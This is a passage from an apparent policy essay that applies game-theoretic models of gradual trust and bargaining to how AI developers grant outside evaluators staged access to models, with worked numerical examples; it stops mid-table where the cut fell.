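Part of the improvement comes from smaller gambles and part from learning. We can separate these effects by assuming that leaks are accidents, with an independent 5% chance in each slice whoever the evaluator is. The developer then learns nothing from a first slice without a leak. The cautious developer still values the slices at +0.28, well above full access at once. The bold developer values them at about +0.48, slightly below full access at once, because a leak ends the arrangement and forfeits the remaining gains. For a bold developer, slicing is better than full access at once only if early conduct helps predict later conduct.

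The calculation also assumes that a leak exposes only one slice. Real levels of access usually build on one another, as the three levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues do, so a leak at the third stage could expose everything. The developer would then lose 6 from a leak at the second stage and 9 from one at the third, but still only 3 from one at the first. If every opportunist waited for the third stage, the cautious developer would value the arrangement at −0.21 and refuse it. Most of the benefit of starting small therefore depends on when opportunists choose to leak.

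### When does an opportunist strike?

Hua and Watson analyse this choice in a game between a principal (here, the developer) and an agent (the evaluator). In each period the principal picks a stake between 0 and 1. The agent sees the stake and either cooperates or betrays. If it cooperates, both earn a payoff proportional to the stake and the game continues. If it betrays, it gets a larger one-time gain, the principal takes a loss, and the game ends. Only the agent knows how much it would gain from betraying.

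The simplest opportunist earns nothing by behaving well and cares only about the moment of betrayal. Let d be its discount factor, the value today of one unit received at the next stage. If it strikes now, it gets the present stake s. If it waits one stage, it gets the next stake s′, which is worth d × s′ today. It therefore prefers to strike now when

s′ ≤ s/d.

If no stake is more than 1/d times the one before, the opportunist gains nothing by waiting and strikes at the first stage. If the stakes grow faster than that, it waits. When a stake is exactly 1/d times the one before, the opportunist is indifferent between striking and waiting, and these examples assume that it strikes.

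An opportunist with d = 0.8 loses nothing by striking early as long as access grows by no more than 25% per stage. A developer that starts at one tenth of full access needs eleven 25% increases to reach full access, because ten would multiply the starting level by only 9.3. With d = 0.5, access can double at each stage, and four increases are enough.

| Opportunist's discount factor | Largest safe increase per stage | Increases needed from one tenth | Increases needed from one third |
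|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 4 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 11 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 22 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 45 | 22 |

A developer in a hurry might double access at every stage even though d is 0.8. The stakes would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, which the opportunist would value at the outset at 0.10, 0.16, 0.26, 0.41 and 0.41. The opportunist would therefore behave perfectly for three stages and strike at the fourth or fifth. The developer would lose at least 7.2, compared with 0.9 if the opportunist had struck at the start, and the good conduct it saw in the first three stages would be useless as evidence.

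An evaluator may have a low discount factor, d, because it is impatient or because it might lose the contract. If it sees a one-in-five chance of losing the contract before the next stage, its d is 0.8 even if it is perfectly patient. Insecure arrangements therefore have the odd advantage of encouraging opportunists to reveal themselves early. But the developer doesn't know d, so it has to expand access slowly enough to expose the most patient opportunist it wants to catch. An employee who hopes to sell a secret before changing jobs may have a low d, while a spy for a foreign government may have a d so close to 1 that no practical schedule is slow enough.

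Good behaviour usually pays something too, in fees or access to interesting work. Call this income w per stage and the gain from betrayal z, both for each unit of stake. The largest safe increase becomes

s′/s = (1 − w/z)/d,

which is Hua and Watson's growth formula in different letters. If honest income is a tenth of what betrayal would bring and d is 0.8, the limit falls from 25% to 12.5% per stage, and the climb from one tenth takes twenty increases instead of eleven. An opportunist that is comfortable where it is can afford to wait.

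Once w reaches (1 − d)z, the limit falls to zero growth and the evaluator has no reason to betray even at a constant stake. With d = 0.8, this happens when betrayal would bring no more than five stages' honest income. Hua and Watson define a good type this way, so an evaluator they count as trustworthy may just have more to lose rather than be virtuous. A developer could turn some opportunists into trustworthy partners by offering longer and better-paid work, although this would also make them more dependent on its money.

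### A first stage with something to steal

The growth rule can fail if misconduct carries a fixed penalty, such as the risk of prosecution or a bad conscience. Suppose the opportunist faces a penalty of 0.2 for striking, whatever the stake. At one tenth of full access a strike would leave it worse off, so it doesn't make the small early strike that would have exposed it. On the schedule of eleven increases, with d = 0.8, it now does best by waiting until the eleventh stage to strike, when it can exploit 93% of full access.

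The developer can repair the schedule by applying the growth limit to what the opportunist would keep after the cost. The schedule would have to start at, say, 0.3, where a strike leaves the opportunist with 0.1, and let that remainder grow by 25% per stage. Ten increases then lead to full access, but the developer loses 2.7 instead of 0.9 if the opportunist strikes early. Some of the caution in a very small first stage is wasted, because if nobody would bother to steal what the stage contains, the developer loses time and learns only whether the evaluator is competent.

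Starting small may still be a useful way to learn about competence. Hua and Watson point out that it can make sense even when neither side hides anything, if both are unsure how well they will work together. Anthropic controls new evaluators more closely while they get to know its models, which partly serves this purpose.

A strike also counts as evidence only if the developer detects it. Suppose that 5% of evaluators are opportunists, that they all strike at the first stage, and that the developer detects half of the strikes. After a stage with no detected leak, the probability that the evaluator is an opportunist falls from 5% to about 2.6%. If the developer detects only one strike in ten, the probability falls only to 4.5%, so a clean record is very weak evidence. Starting small protects better against downloads than against leaked ideas, because downloads leave traces in a log, while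 an architectural idea that someone remembers and later mentions to a competitor does not.

### Keeping to the schedule

A slow schedule works only if the evaluator believes the developer will follow it. Suppose the developer has announced eleven increases and the evaluator has completed the first stage without a leak. Under the plan, an opportunist would already have leaked, so the developer can be sure that the evaluator is trustworthy. The sensible choice is then to grant full access at once, because the developer has no reason to continue with ten months of small increases, and the evaluator's staff, who want to get on with their work, will say so.

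An opportunist can foresee this. With d = 0.8, striking at the opening stake of 0.10 and waiting for the second stake of 0.125 are both worth 0.10 to it. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer will skip straight to full access, waiting is worth 0.17. Slower growth hardly helps. With increases of 15% instead of 25%, the opportunist would still prefer to wait if it thought the chance of a skip was above about 1%. So when the developer is free to reward good behaviour generously, opportunists behave well too, and their good behaviour is no longer evidence that they deserve the reward.

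Commitment removes that freedom. Hua and Watson examine which plan a principal would choose if it could bind itself. If the principal would lose more from betrayal than any opportunist would gain, it prefers a plan that exposes all opportunists in the first period. If it would lose less than any of them would gain, it prefers a plan under which they cooperate until the stakes approach their peak. These results match those of Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), which has a single kind of opportunist and treats time as continuous. A developer could easily lose more from the leak of a model that helps with cyberattacks than the leaker earns, which favours early exposure. The loss and the gain are closer for a trade secret that a rival would pay for.

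The principal won't stick to either plan if it can revise it along the way. Under the first, it wants to jump ahead after one good period, as in the example above. Under the second, it wants to stall as the peak approaches because it knows a betrayal is coming. Hua and Watson therefore look for plans that the principal would never want to change by jumping ahead or stalling, a condition they call alteration-proofness. Watson imposed a similar condition in 1999 and found that it selected a single path.

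In these plans, opportunists differ in how much they would gain from betrayal. Those with the most to gain betray the principal first, at low stakes, and others follow as the stakes rise. The principal has some doubt until the last opportunist has gone, which keeps it from skipping ahead to higher stakes. The growth rate also falls over time, because the opportunists who remain are the least tempted to betray. With Hua and Watson's illustrative values, their formula allows increases of about 7% per period while the most tempted agents remain and about 1% when only the least tempted are left. A developer might have expected small steps at first and larger ones after a long clean record.

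Their equations also give the opening stake. Let F be the share of the original pool of agents that has not yet betrayed, and let R be the principal's loss from a betrayal at full stake, divided by the value of lasting cooperation at full stake. When periods are very short, each proportional fall in F comes with a proportional rise in the stake that is 1 + R times as large. The product of the stake and F^(1 + R) therefore stays constant. At the end the stake is 1 and F equals s, the share of good types. At the beginning F is 1, so

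opening stake = s^(1 + R).

Hua and Watson state this result for one special case, and the general form follows from the same equations. In the running example, where R is 9, the opening stake is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, if 95% of evaluators are trustworthy. The developer's initial expected gain is also about 0.60, compared with 0.50 if it gave full access at once and the opportunists struck immediately.

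The advantage of staged access over full access at once grows as trustworthy evaluators become rarer. If 90% are trustworthy, the developer starts at 0.35 and expects to gain 0.35, while full access at once would gain it nothing on average. If 80% are trustworthy, it starts at 0.11, and full access at once would bring an average loss of 1. The value of staged access stays positive, as Watson's result predicts, but it can fall below the cost of hiring lawyers and preparing secure rooms.

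Two of the model's assumptions limit how far a developer can rely on these numbers. The principal is risk-neutral, so a cautious developer would want to start lower. The principal also decides alone whether to alter the plan. If the agent decided instead, Hua and Watson expect the stakes to start higher and rise so that the principal gains nothing on average until every opportunist has gone. An evaluator with rare skills that several companies want could push a developer partway toward such a plan.

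A small start doesn't guarantee that cooperation will begin. The game has another equilibrium in which the principal never offers access because it expects the agent to exploit it. The agent would do so, because it expects no further access. Hua and Watson find it implausible that the parties would stay in this equilibrium, since both would be better off if access grew gradually. But a developer and an evaluator that have never dealt with each other could stay in it for some time.

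### What slow growth costs

If each stage lasted 20 business days, the minimum Charnock and colleagues recommend, eleven increases would take 220 business days, or about ten months. Shorter stages wouldn't speed this up much, because an opportunist discounts less between stages that are closer together.

During those ten months, the evaluator would lack the evidence that only deep access gives, and the developer might release the model. Expanding access slowly limits the damage a bad evaluator can do but also delays a good evaluator's work. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how patient the developer is compared with the opportunists it fears.

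Suppose that the developer gains nothing until full access opens, that 5% of evaluators are opportunists with a discount factor d = 0.8, and that access grows as fast as the rule allows. With n increases, the first stage's stake is 0.8^n, and the developer loses 9 × 0.8^n if an evaluator strikes. If the developer's discount factor is also 0.8, its gain of 1 shrinks to 0.8^n because it arrives n stages late. Staging therefore shrinks the gain and the loss by the same factor. A bold developer then does best with no stages, and a cautious one benefits from them only because the whole gamble is smaller.

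A more patient developer has a different problem. The next table shows how much the arrangement is worth to each type at the outset when the developer's discount factor is 0.95, with each outcome counted at its discounted value.

| Increases before full access | Opening stake | Value to the bold developer | Value to the cautious developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +0.50 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 0.41 | +0.59 | +0.46 |
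| 7 | 0.21 | +0.57 | +0.53 |
| 11 | 0.09 | +0.50 | +0.49 |

The bold developer does best with four increases and the cautious one with seven. Eleven is too many for both, and leaves the bold developer no better off than getting full access at once. The two types also disagree less than they did about a single step. The bold developer does only 0.02 worse with seven increases than with four, so an evaluator that doesn't know which type it faces could propose seven with little risk that either would object.

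These opening stakes are lower than the 0.60 in the earlier calculation because the assumptions differ. In that calculation, every stage brought gains in proportion to its depth, so the developer lost less by moving slowly, and it had to choose a plan it would never want to revise. Here the developer gains nothing before the last stage and can bind itself to the schedule. Real evaluations are somewhere in between, since a first round of black-box tests has some value but may not answer the question for which the developer invited outsiders.

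Neither party's discount factor reflects the full harm that delay causes other people. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the public bears most of the harm from finding out ten months late. A schedule that suits both the developer and the evaluator may therefore be too slow for everyone else.

Developers can reduce the delay by letting trust carry over from one model to the next, so that an evaluator doesn't have to start again with each release. In retrospect, METR's history at Anthropic looks like this. METR took a year to go from its first review of a risk report to employee-level access, but it produced useful work throughout. As far as is publicly known, nobody set out these steps in advance, so an opportunist in METR's place could not have known how long it would have to wait or what it would get.

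Trust could also carry over from one developer to another. Hua and Watson describe a model by Ghosh and Ray (1996) in which people who cheat can leave and find new partners who know nothing of their past. New partners therefore keep cooperation low at first, which punishes anyone who cheats and moves on, but honest people also have to start slowly with each new partner. If AI developers told one another about evaluators' security breaches, an evaluator with a good record could start with more access at its second company, and one with a bad record would find it harder to start again.

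### When the developer is the opportunist

An evaluator also takes risks when it agrees to a review. It lends the developer its name, spends staff time, and may reveal private tests. An opportunistic developer could announce the partnership, take the credit, and then restrict access or end the arrangement. It could also train its models on the evaluator's tests, which would make the tests useless for evaluating later models.

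The growth rule also applies to these stakes. An evaluator can reveal a few test questions at the first stage and more at each later one. If the number grows slowly enough, a developer that intends to misuse the questions has no reason to wait for more, so the evaluator loses a few questions instead of its whole collection. The evaluator could also run the tests on its own computers, though the developer might still be able to record the questions its model receives.

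The evaluator's name is harder to divide, because the developer gets much of its value from the first announcement. Suppose that a completed review is worth 1 to the developer in credibility, and that the developer gets 0.6 of this when it announces the partnership. Granting the promised access would then gain it only the remaining 0.4. If the risk and effort of granting access amount to 0.5, the developer would be better off finding a reason to stop. Had the evaluator withheld its name until the end, the developer would still have had the full 1 to gain and would have continued. The evaluator can do its whole job before the developer uses its name, but it can't assess trade secrets that it hasn't seen.

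Recent practice has been the opposite. Anthropic announced its partnership with Faculty before settling the terms, and OpenAI announced its four assessors before they had published anything under the new agreements. A trustworthy developer would want early credit as much as an opportunist would, so these announcements don't show that either company is an opportunist. An early announcement also means outsiders will notice if the promised report never appears. But an evaluator that allows one gives up some of its leverage at the start.

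A developer's temptation to stop also depends on what it could do without the evaluator, which the evaluator often can't see. The economist Halac studied a similar relationship between a principal and an agent. Only the principal knows how good its outside option is, and the better that option, the less it values the relationship. Each period, one party proposes a fixed wage, which a court could enforce, and a further payment based on results, which relies on the parties' willingness to honour it.

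Access agreements have the same two parts. A contract can guarantee a number of days on site or a particular version of the model. Deeper access after a good first stage, like the expansion Anthropic has said it would consider for SecureBio, is a discretionary reward. A developer that could easily release its model without the review, or replace the evaluator, has less reason to deliver that reward. An evaluator that suspects this should want more of its access guaranteed, even if it gets less in total.

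The two sides' interests in a gradual start can conflict, because the developer wants the first stage to be shallow and the evaluator doesn't want to put its name to a shallow review. They can meet both demands by tying the use of the evaluator's name to the depth of its access. The evaluator would give no public endorsement at the first stage, state what it examined at the second, and publish conclusions under its own name once it has seen enough to defend them. Each side's stake then grows with the other's, much as the partners' stakes do in Watson's two-sided model.

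### Do people behave this way?

Laboratory experiments suggest that people understand the value of a small start. In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) studied a game in which group members choose how much to contribute to a common good. Each member would like the others to contribute, and fears being the only one who does. Players could raise their contributions in small commitments as they watched the rest of the group. In the first of two experiments, the chance to commit step by step could increase what the group produced.

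Hua and Watson summarise three later experiments that are closer to the theory. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2019) had subjects play a prisoner's dilemma twice. Each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The subjects chose how to divide the stakes between the two rounds, and they started small to achieve cooperation. Since nobody imposed the small start, the result suggests that people recognise its advantages without knowing the theory.

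Ye and colleagues (2020) set the stakes themselves and varied the sequence between groups. Their subjects played several periods of a weakest-link game, in which a group's success depends on its least cooperative member. Groups cooperated more when the stakes began low and rose gradually. But this is better evidence about coordination than about trust. In a weakest-link game, a player who expects everyone else to cooperate wants to cooperate too, whereas an opportunistic evaluator wants to exploit a developer it expects to be generous.

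Kartal, Müller and Tremewan ran the experiment most like staged access, which Hua and Watson cite in a 2019 version. Subjects were paired in partnerships with no fixed end, and different groups could choose from different levels of stakes. When information was very unequal, players who had the option to start small and raise the stakes gradually used it and managed to build trust. This supports the theory's central claim that intermediate stakes make cooperation possible where hidden types would otherwise prevent it.

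The experiments are good evidence for starting with little access and increasing it, but they don't show whether a developer should take four steps or eleven. The safe growth rate depends on the opportunist's discount factor and on what it would gain, and in a laboratory the experimenters set that gain. Subjects also play for small sums, and a person who risks a few dollars on a stranger may behave very differently when a mistake could end a career or help someone attack a hospital's computers. If large stakes make people more cautious, developers will start lower than laboratory subjects do, and opportunists who face prison may wait for a larger gain.

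Detection is probably a larger difference. A laboratory subject learns at the end of the round whether the partner cooperated, but a developer may learn of a leak months later or never, and may be unable to tell which of several evaluators was responsible. Increasing access gradually, which builds trust in the laboratory, would therefore give the developer much weaker evidence.

Staged access resembles venture capital, where investors commonly fund a new company in instalments and can stop if it disappoints them. Hua and Watson's model predicts that when a business is hard for investors to judge, first investments will be smaller and the wait before a public offering longer. They report that this fits empirical studies by Gompers (1995) and Tian (2011). The pattern could have other explanations, such as investors waiting to learn whether the technology works. The comparison is also imperfect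 because investors can lose only what they have put in, whereas a developer that stops after the first stage can still suffer from everything the evaluator learned there.

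## How does a hidden attitude to risk change the bargain?

So far the developer has set the schedule, and the evaluator has only chosen how to behave under it. In practice the two sides negotiate, as evaluators did with Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026. Attitudes to risk matter in a negotiation because a party that turns down an offer may get a better one or none at all. A party that dislikes risk usually settles for less, but that dislike can win it better terms if the agreement itself is dangerous.

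### Taking turns to make offers

Suppose an evaluator will check documents that the developer has already decided to publish, so nothing can leak. The review is worth 1 to the two together, and they only have to agree on how to share that 1, for example through the evaluator's fee.

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed the standard version of this problem. One party proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal. This can continue forever. Each round of delay makes an agreement worth less, at a rate set by the discount factors d₁ for the party that proposes first and d₂ for the other.

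Anyone can claim that an offer is final, but the claim has no force if the speaker would go on negotiating after a refusal. Rubinstein therefore looked for plans that each party would still want to follow at every point, even after a move that nobody expected. Game theorists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a proposer offers exactly what the other side could get by refusing, since a lower offer would fail and a higher one would waste money. Let x be the share that the first party keeps when it proposes, and y the share that the second party keeps when it proposes. Then

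1 − x = d₂ × y and 1 − y = d₁ × x,

which gives

x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁ × d₂).

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer keeps 0.53, a small advantage that comes from going first. A more patient party always does at least as well as a less patient one would in its place.

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), includes a short proof by Shaked and Sutton that this is the only equilibrium. Shaked and Sutton compare the best and worst shares a party could get in any equilibrium. Both shares must satisfy the same pair of equations, which has only one solution, so they are equal. The parties also agree immediately, because each can work out where further haggling would lead.

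Hidden information is a natural explanation for why real negotiations often take months, but the parties' attitudes to time could also explain it. *Time Preferences and Bargaining* (2018) shows that agreement stays unique and efficient if people give extra weight to the present. Some other attitudes to time allow equilibria in which the parties agree late, after gradually increasing offers, even when neither is hiding anything.

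### When a refusal can end the talks

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied a second reason to settle, the risk that the talks break down. An access negotiation could break down because the release date passes or another company hires the evaluator's staff. Let q be the probability that the talks survive a refusal, and let a breakdown be worth 0 to both sides.

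A convenient utility function for this case is x^k, where x is a party's share. A party with k = 1 is risk-neutral. A party with k = 1/2 values each share at its square root, so it would accept a sure 0.25 in place of an even chance of winning 1. The function works only for gains, so the running example, which has a possible loss of 9, needs a different one.

A party that has an offer of x can accept it or refuse and hope for y in the next round. The two are equally good if

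x^k = q × y^k, or x = q^(1/k) × y.

A risk-neutral party with a discount factor of q^(1/k) would make the same choice. Fear of a breakdown therefore has the same effect as impatience, and Rubinstein's formula still gives the division. If the talks have a 90% chance of continuing after each refusal, a party with k = 1 behaves as if its discount factor were 0.90, and one with k = 1/2 as if it were 0.81. The results in the next table are original calculations, as are the other worked figures in this section without a cited source.

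| First proposer | Other party | First proposer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Risk-neutral | 0.53 |
| Cautious (k = 1/2) | Risk-neutral | 0.37 |
| Risk-neutral | Cautious (k = 1/2) | 0.70 |
| Cautious (k = 1/2) | Cautious (k = 1/2) | 0.55 |

If only the first proposer is cautious, its share falls from 0.53 to 0.37, a loss far larger than its gain from moving first.

As the risk of breakdown after each refusal shrinks towards zero, the advantage of going first disappears, and a cautious party's share against a risk-neutral one approaches k/(1 + k), or one third if k = 1/2. John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution gives the same division. It maximises the product of the two parties' utility gains over their disagreement points. Here that product is x^k × (1 − x), which is largest when the cautious party's share, x, is k/(1 + k). Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed that the two approaches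 agree generally, as long as the utilities and the disagreement point reflect whatever gives the parties a reason to settle.

The disagreement point needs to be chosen carefully, because what a party gets if the talks collapse by accident affects the division directly, while an alternative it could take at any time may not. Suppose both discount factors are 0.9, the developer proposes first, and the evaluator could work for another company instead. In the model that Binmore and colleagues describe in their survey, a job worth 0.4 to the evaluator changes nothing, because everyone knows it would stay and get 0.47 by bargaining. If the other job is worth 0.6, the developer has to match it and keeps only 0.4.

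The share a party loses by being cautious also depends on the amount being divided. Under Nash's solution, the cautious developer of the running example, whose risk aversion is 0.2, would get 49% of a sure gain of 1, slightly less than an equal share. If the two sides were dividing 10, it would get about 40%. A party with k = 1/2 gets a third whatever the amount, so the table above describes a party much more cautious about small sums than this developer.

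Risk aversion may also not be the real cause of the penalty. Standard theory uses a single curve to describe how much a party values extra money and how much it dislikes gambling. In Menahem Yaari's alternative, the dual theory, people who dislike risk give bad outcomes extra weight but value each extra unit of money equally. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, applied this theory to Nash's problem and Rubinstein's game. They found that risk aversion affected the division only when the outcome was random, and then it increased the cautious party's share. Osborne (2009), in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, used a more conventional approach and also found that one party's greater caution can hurt its opponent. A cautious negotiator therefore may not do worse, even when nobody can lose by agreeing.

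### When one side can only guess

On the standard theory, a cautious developer would want to seem bold when it and the auditor are dividing a certain gain. Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, studied an impatient bargainer's similar incentive to seem patient. Since fear of a breakdown affects bargaining in the same way as impatience, his analysis also applies to a hidden attitude to risk.

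The parties take turns as before, and everyone knows the first party's preferences. The second party is either weak, meaning it loses a lot from delay, or strong. Only the second party knows which, but both know the probability the first party assigns to each type. The first party updates these probabilities after every move using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

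Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe after a move that neither type was expected to make, so many equilibria are possible. If the first party would treat any unexpected offer as proof of weakness, the second party will avoid making one, and a wide range of opening demands can be part of an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues even construct an equilibrium in which both sides demand everything for many rounds because whoever softened first would get worse terms.

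Rubinstein narrowed the possibilities by restricting what the first party may conclude from a refusal followed by a counter-offer:

- If the counter-offer would leave the strong type better off than the offer it refused, but the weak type worse off, the first party concludes that it faces the strong type.
- If both types would be better off, the first party doesn't become any more confident that it faces the strong type.

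Once a party becomes certain, it also stays certain. These restrictions typically leave only one equilibrium, which depends on the first party's initial belief.

The survey covers the case where each party loses a fixed amount for every round of delay. Suppose the first party loses 0.1 per round, the weak type 0.3 and the strong type 0.05. If the first party thinks the chance that it faces the weak type is above 50%, it demands everything. The weak type accepts, while the strong type refuses and settles one round later, leaving the first party 0.7. If the chance is between 37.5% and 50%, the first party asks for 0.3. The weak type accepts, while the strong type refuses and gets everything in the next round. Below 37.5%, the first party asks for 0.05 and both types accept immediately. The jumps between these outcomes are so large because fixed losses produce extreme divisions even when nobody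 hides anything.

Rubinstein's theorem also covers discount factors, which are what the comparison with risk requires. Suppose a risk-neutral evaluator proposes first, the talks have a 90% chance of surviving each refusal, and the developer is either bold (k = 1) or cautious (k = 1/2). Let w be the probability that the evaluator gives to the cautious type. If the evaluator tries to separate the two, it asks for a share x that only the cautious developer accepts. The bold one refuses and offers the evaluator y. The two shares have to satisfy

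1 − x = 0.81 × (1 − y)

y = 0.9 × [w × x + (1 − w) × 0.9 × y].

Under the first equation, the cautious developer gains nothing by copying the bold one's refusal. Under the second, the bold developer can't gain by offering the evaluator less. Both types would be tempted to make a lower offer, so the evaluator would learn nothing from it and would do better to refuse.

The evaluator gains from separating cautious developers from bold ones only if w is above about 68%. Below that, it asks for 0.53, as it would if it knew the developer was bold, and both types accept. If w is 80%, it asks for 0.62. The cautious developer accepts, while the bold one refuses and offers 0.54, which the evaluator accepts if the talks have not broken down.

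Secrecy helps the cautious developer and can hurt the bold one. A cautious developer gets 0.47 when the evaluator thinks it is probably bold, rather than the 0.30 it would get if its attitude were public. A bold developer that the evaluator thinks is probably cautious has to prove it is bold, and each time it does so it has a 10% chance of losing the whole deal.

These numbers depend on the restriction on beliefs, and Binmore and colleagues thought it premature to recommend any such restriction for general use, because game theory offered no firm basis for choosing one. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2015), in *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining*, returned to the case of a party with one of two hidden discount factors and again found many equilibria. Adding a slight possibility that one side is simply stubborn leaves a single solution with almost no delay, but the amount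 of delay depends on which kinds of stubbornness the model allows. The theory is better at identifying who has a reason to pretend than at predicting how long the pretence will delay an agreement.

### What silence can reveal

In Rubinstein's models, a party that refuses an offer has to reply in the next round. Admati and Perry (1987), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, let that party choose how long to wait, and found that a strong party may use the wait to prove its strength. In the survey's fixed-cost version, the first party thinks the second is probably weak and demands everything. A weak second party accepts, but a strong one stays silent until the delay would have cost a weak party 1, the whole amount at stake, and then offers the first party nothing. The first party accepts because a weak party could not have gained by waiting so long. If delay costs the weak party 0.3 per round,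 the silence lasts three and a third rounds.

In Admati and Perry's game, a strong party proves itself by accepting a certain loss from waiting, so the wait doesn't get shorter when the parties can reply faster. In Rubinstein's game, a strong party proves itself by refusing once, which takes almost no time if rounds are short.

The same reasoning applies to boldness if silence puts the deal at risk. Suppose that, under Nash bargaining with a risk-neutral evaluator, a developer known to be cautious would get one third of a sure gain of 1, and one known to be bold would get half. To show that it is bold, a developer has to stay silent long enough that a cautious one would rather take its third immediately. With k = 1/2, this happens once the chance that the talks survive has fallen to the square root of 2/3, or about 82%. The bold developer then faces an 18% risk of getting nothing, but waiting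 is still worth 0.41 to it, more than the 0.33 it could have had at once. The silence may need to last only a few days if the risk to the talks builds up quickly, or months if it builds up slowly.

A developer that can safely wait proves nothing about its courage by waiting. It may have patience, or its lawyers may be busy.

In Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (1992), a buyer and a seller each know privately what an item is worth to them, and both discount the future at the same known rate. At first neither makes an offer. Each becomes more pessimistic as time passes, because a party with a lot to gain would already have made one. Eventually the one with more to gain makes an offer that reveals its value. The other accepts, or waits to show that its own gain is small and then makes a counter-offer, which the first accepts. If a deal would benefit both,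 they reach one after at most two offers.

Cramton's formula for the second wait shows how much value this communication can destroy. If replies can be almost immediate, a buyer with half as much to gain as one who is just willing to accept the seller's offer has to wait until discounting has halved the value of any deal. The wait establishes that the gain is small, but the parties lose half of it.

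Cramton notes that this is one of a continuum of possible equilibria, and he assumes that both traders are risk-neutral. His model still suggests that a developer may also stay silent because it expects little benefit from the review. A developer that fears a leak values access less, so its caution would make it wait longer, whereas one that fears a breakdown would answer sooner. An evaluator that has heard nothing for a month therefore can't assume that the developer is bold.

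An evaluator that several companies want to hire may find it harder to learn which of them really need better terms, because it may not wait long enough to find out. Wickelgren shows a similar effect in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, where the option to stop bargaining and sell elsewhere can make a seller worse off. A buyer with a low valuation can no longer prove it by waiting, because the seller may leave. Buyers with high valuations then become less willing to accept the first offer.

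### Deals that never happen

Hidden information can also prevent a worthwhile deal altogether. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under certain conditions, no negotiating procedure can guarantee a trade every time an item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) sets out the conditions. The buyer and seller are both risk-neutral and negotiate over one item. Each has a private value for it, independent of the other's, which can lie anywhere in a continuous range. The two ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile. Both parties are free to walk away, and nobody subsidises them.

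It is difficult to get both sides to tell the truth, because a seller gains by overstating what the good is worth to it and a buyer gains by understating it. One way to remove this incentive is to give each side the entire gain from the trade. But the trade produces that gain only once, so someone else would have to pay the second share. The two sides can't pay it themselves, because buyers and sellers with the least to gain would walk away rather than contribute.

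If the seller's and buyer's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best procedure captures 84% of the possible gains. In this procedure, both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two. In the best equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12, so they trade only if the gain is more than 0.25. If access costs a developer 0.5 and is worth 0.7 to an evaluator, the developer asks for 0.58, the evaluator offers 0.55, and they lose a gain of 0.2.

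Whether a hidden attitude to risk causes this problem depends on what the risk is. Ausubel and colleagues emphasise that the theorem concerns hidden valuations. If the parties are unsure only of each other's discount factors or costs of delay, they can avoid any loss by trading at a price between their known valuations. Fear of a breakdown works like a discount factor, so hiding it needn't prevent an efficient deal. When two parties share a sure gain of 1, both know a deal is worthwhile, however much either fears a breakdown.

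Fear of a leak changes how much the developer values giving access. In the running example, full access is worth +0.50 to a bold developer and −0.39 to a cautious one. If the evaluator's value for access is also private and may be less than 0.39, neither side can be sure that a deal makes sense. The theorem still doesn't apply exactly, because it assumes risk-neutral parties and a continuous range of values. The example has only two types of developer, and one is risk-averse. With only a few types, efficient trade is sometimes possible.

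The two sides may still fail to agree on access even when a deal is possible. Suppose everyone knows that full access is worth 1 to the evaluator. A concession worth 0.39 from the evaluator would satisfy both types of developer and leave the evaluator with 0.61. But if the evaluator can make a single final offer, it could instead ask the developer for a concession worth 0.50, such as wide publication rights. A bold developer would barely accept this and a cautious one would refuse, so the evaluator would get 1.50 from a bold developer and nothing from a cautious one. It prefers the tougher offer if it thinks the chance of a bold developer is above about 41%. At even odds, half of the negotiations would therefore end without access, although a deal was possible in all of them.

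### When the agreement is the gamble

Earlier work found that risk aversion is a disadvantage when the parties are dividing something riskless. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, also allow agreements that are lotteries. If a lottery may leave a player worse off than no agreement would, a more risk-averse player needs better terms to compensate for the risk. For cases where the disagreement outcome is certain, Roth and Rothblum work out when risk aversion helps a player under Nash's solution, when it hurts, and when it makes no difference.

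Access with a possible leak is an agreement of this type. The cautious developer needs a concession worth 0.39 to be as well off as if it had refused. The concession could be money, a narrower right to publish, or a promise by the evaluator to pay part of the damage. The calculation is simple because, with the running example's utility function, a concession of fixed value raises the certainty equivalent of any gamble by that value.

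Under Nash's solution, a risk-neutral evaluator that values full access at 1 would give the bold developer a concession of 0.25. Both would then be 0.75 better off than without a deal. The cautious developer would get a concession of 0.69. It needs 0.39 of this to break even, and the other 0.30 is its share of the surplus.

The cautious developer gets better terms but values its deal at 0.30, while the bold developer values its own at 0.75. If the bold developer got the cautious one's concession, it would value its deal at 1.19, so it has good reason to exaggerate its fear of leaks.

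### Which attitude is worth faking?

A party gains by appearing bold if the worst outcome it faces is a failure to agree, but it may gain by appearing cautious if an agreement could leave it worse off than no agreement. The same developer may therefore have reason to seem relaxed about losing the deal when it negotiates a fee for reviewing public documents, and anxious about leaks when it negotiates access to the model.

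When both fears are present, their relative size matters. The next table uses Nash's solution and the two developers from the running example. In the last row, the evaluator's value for access has also fallen to a third.

| What they negotiate | Bold developer gets | Cautious developer gets | Attitude worth faking |
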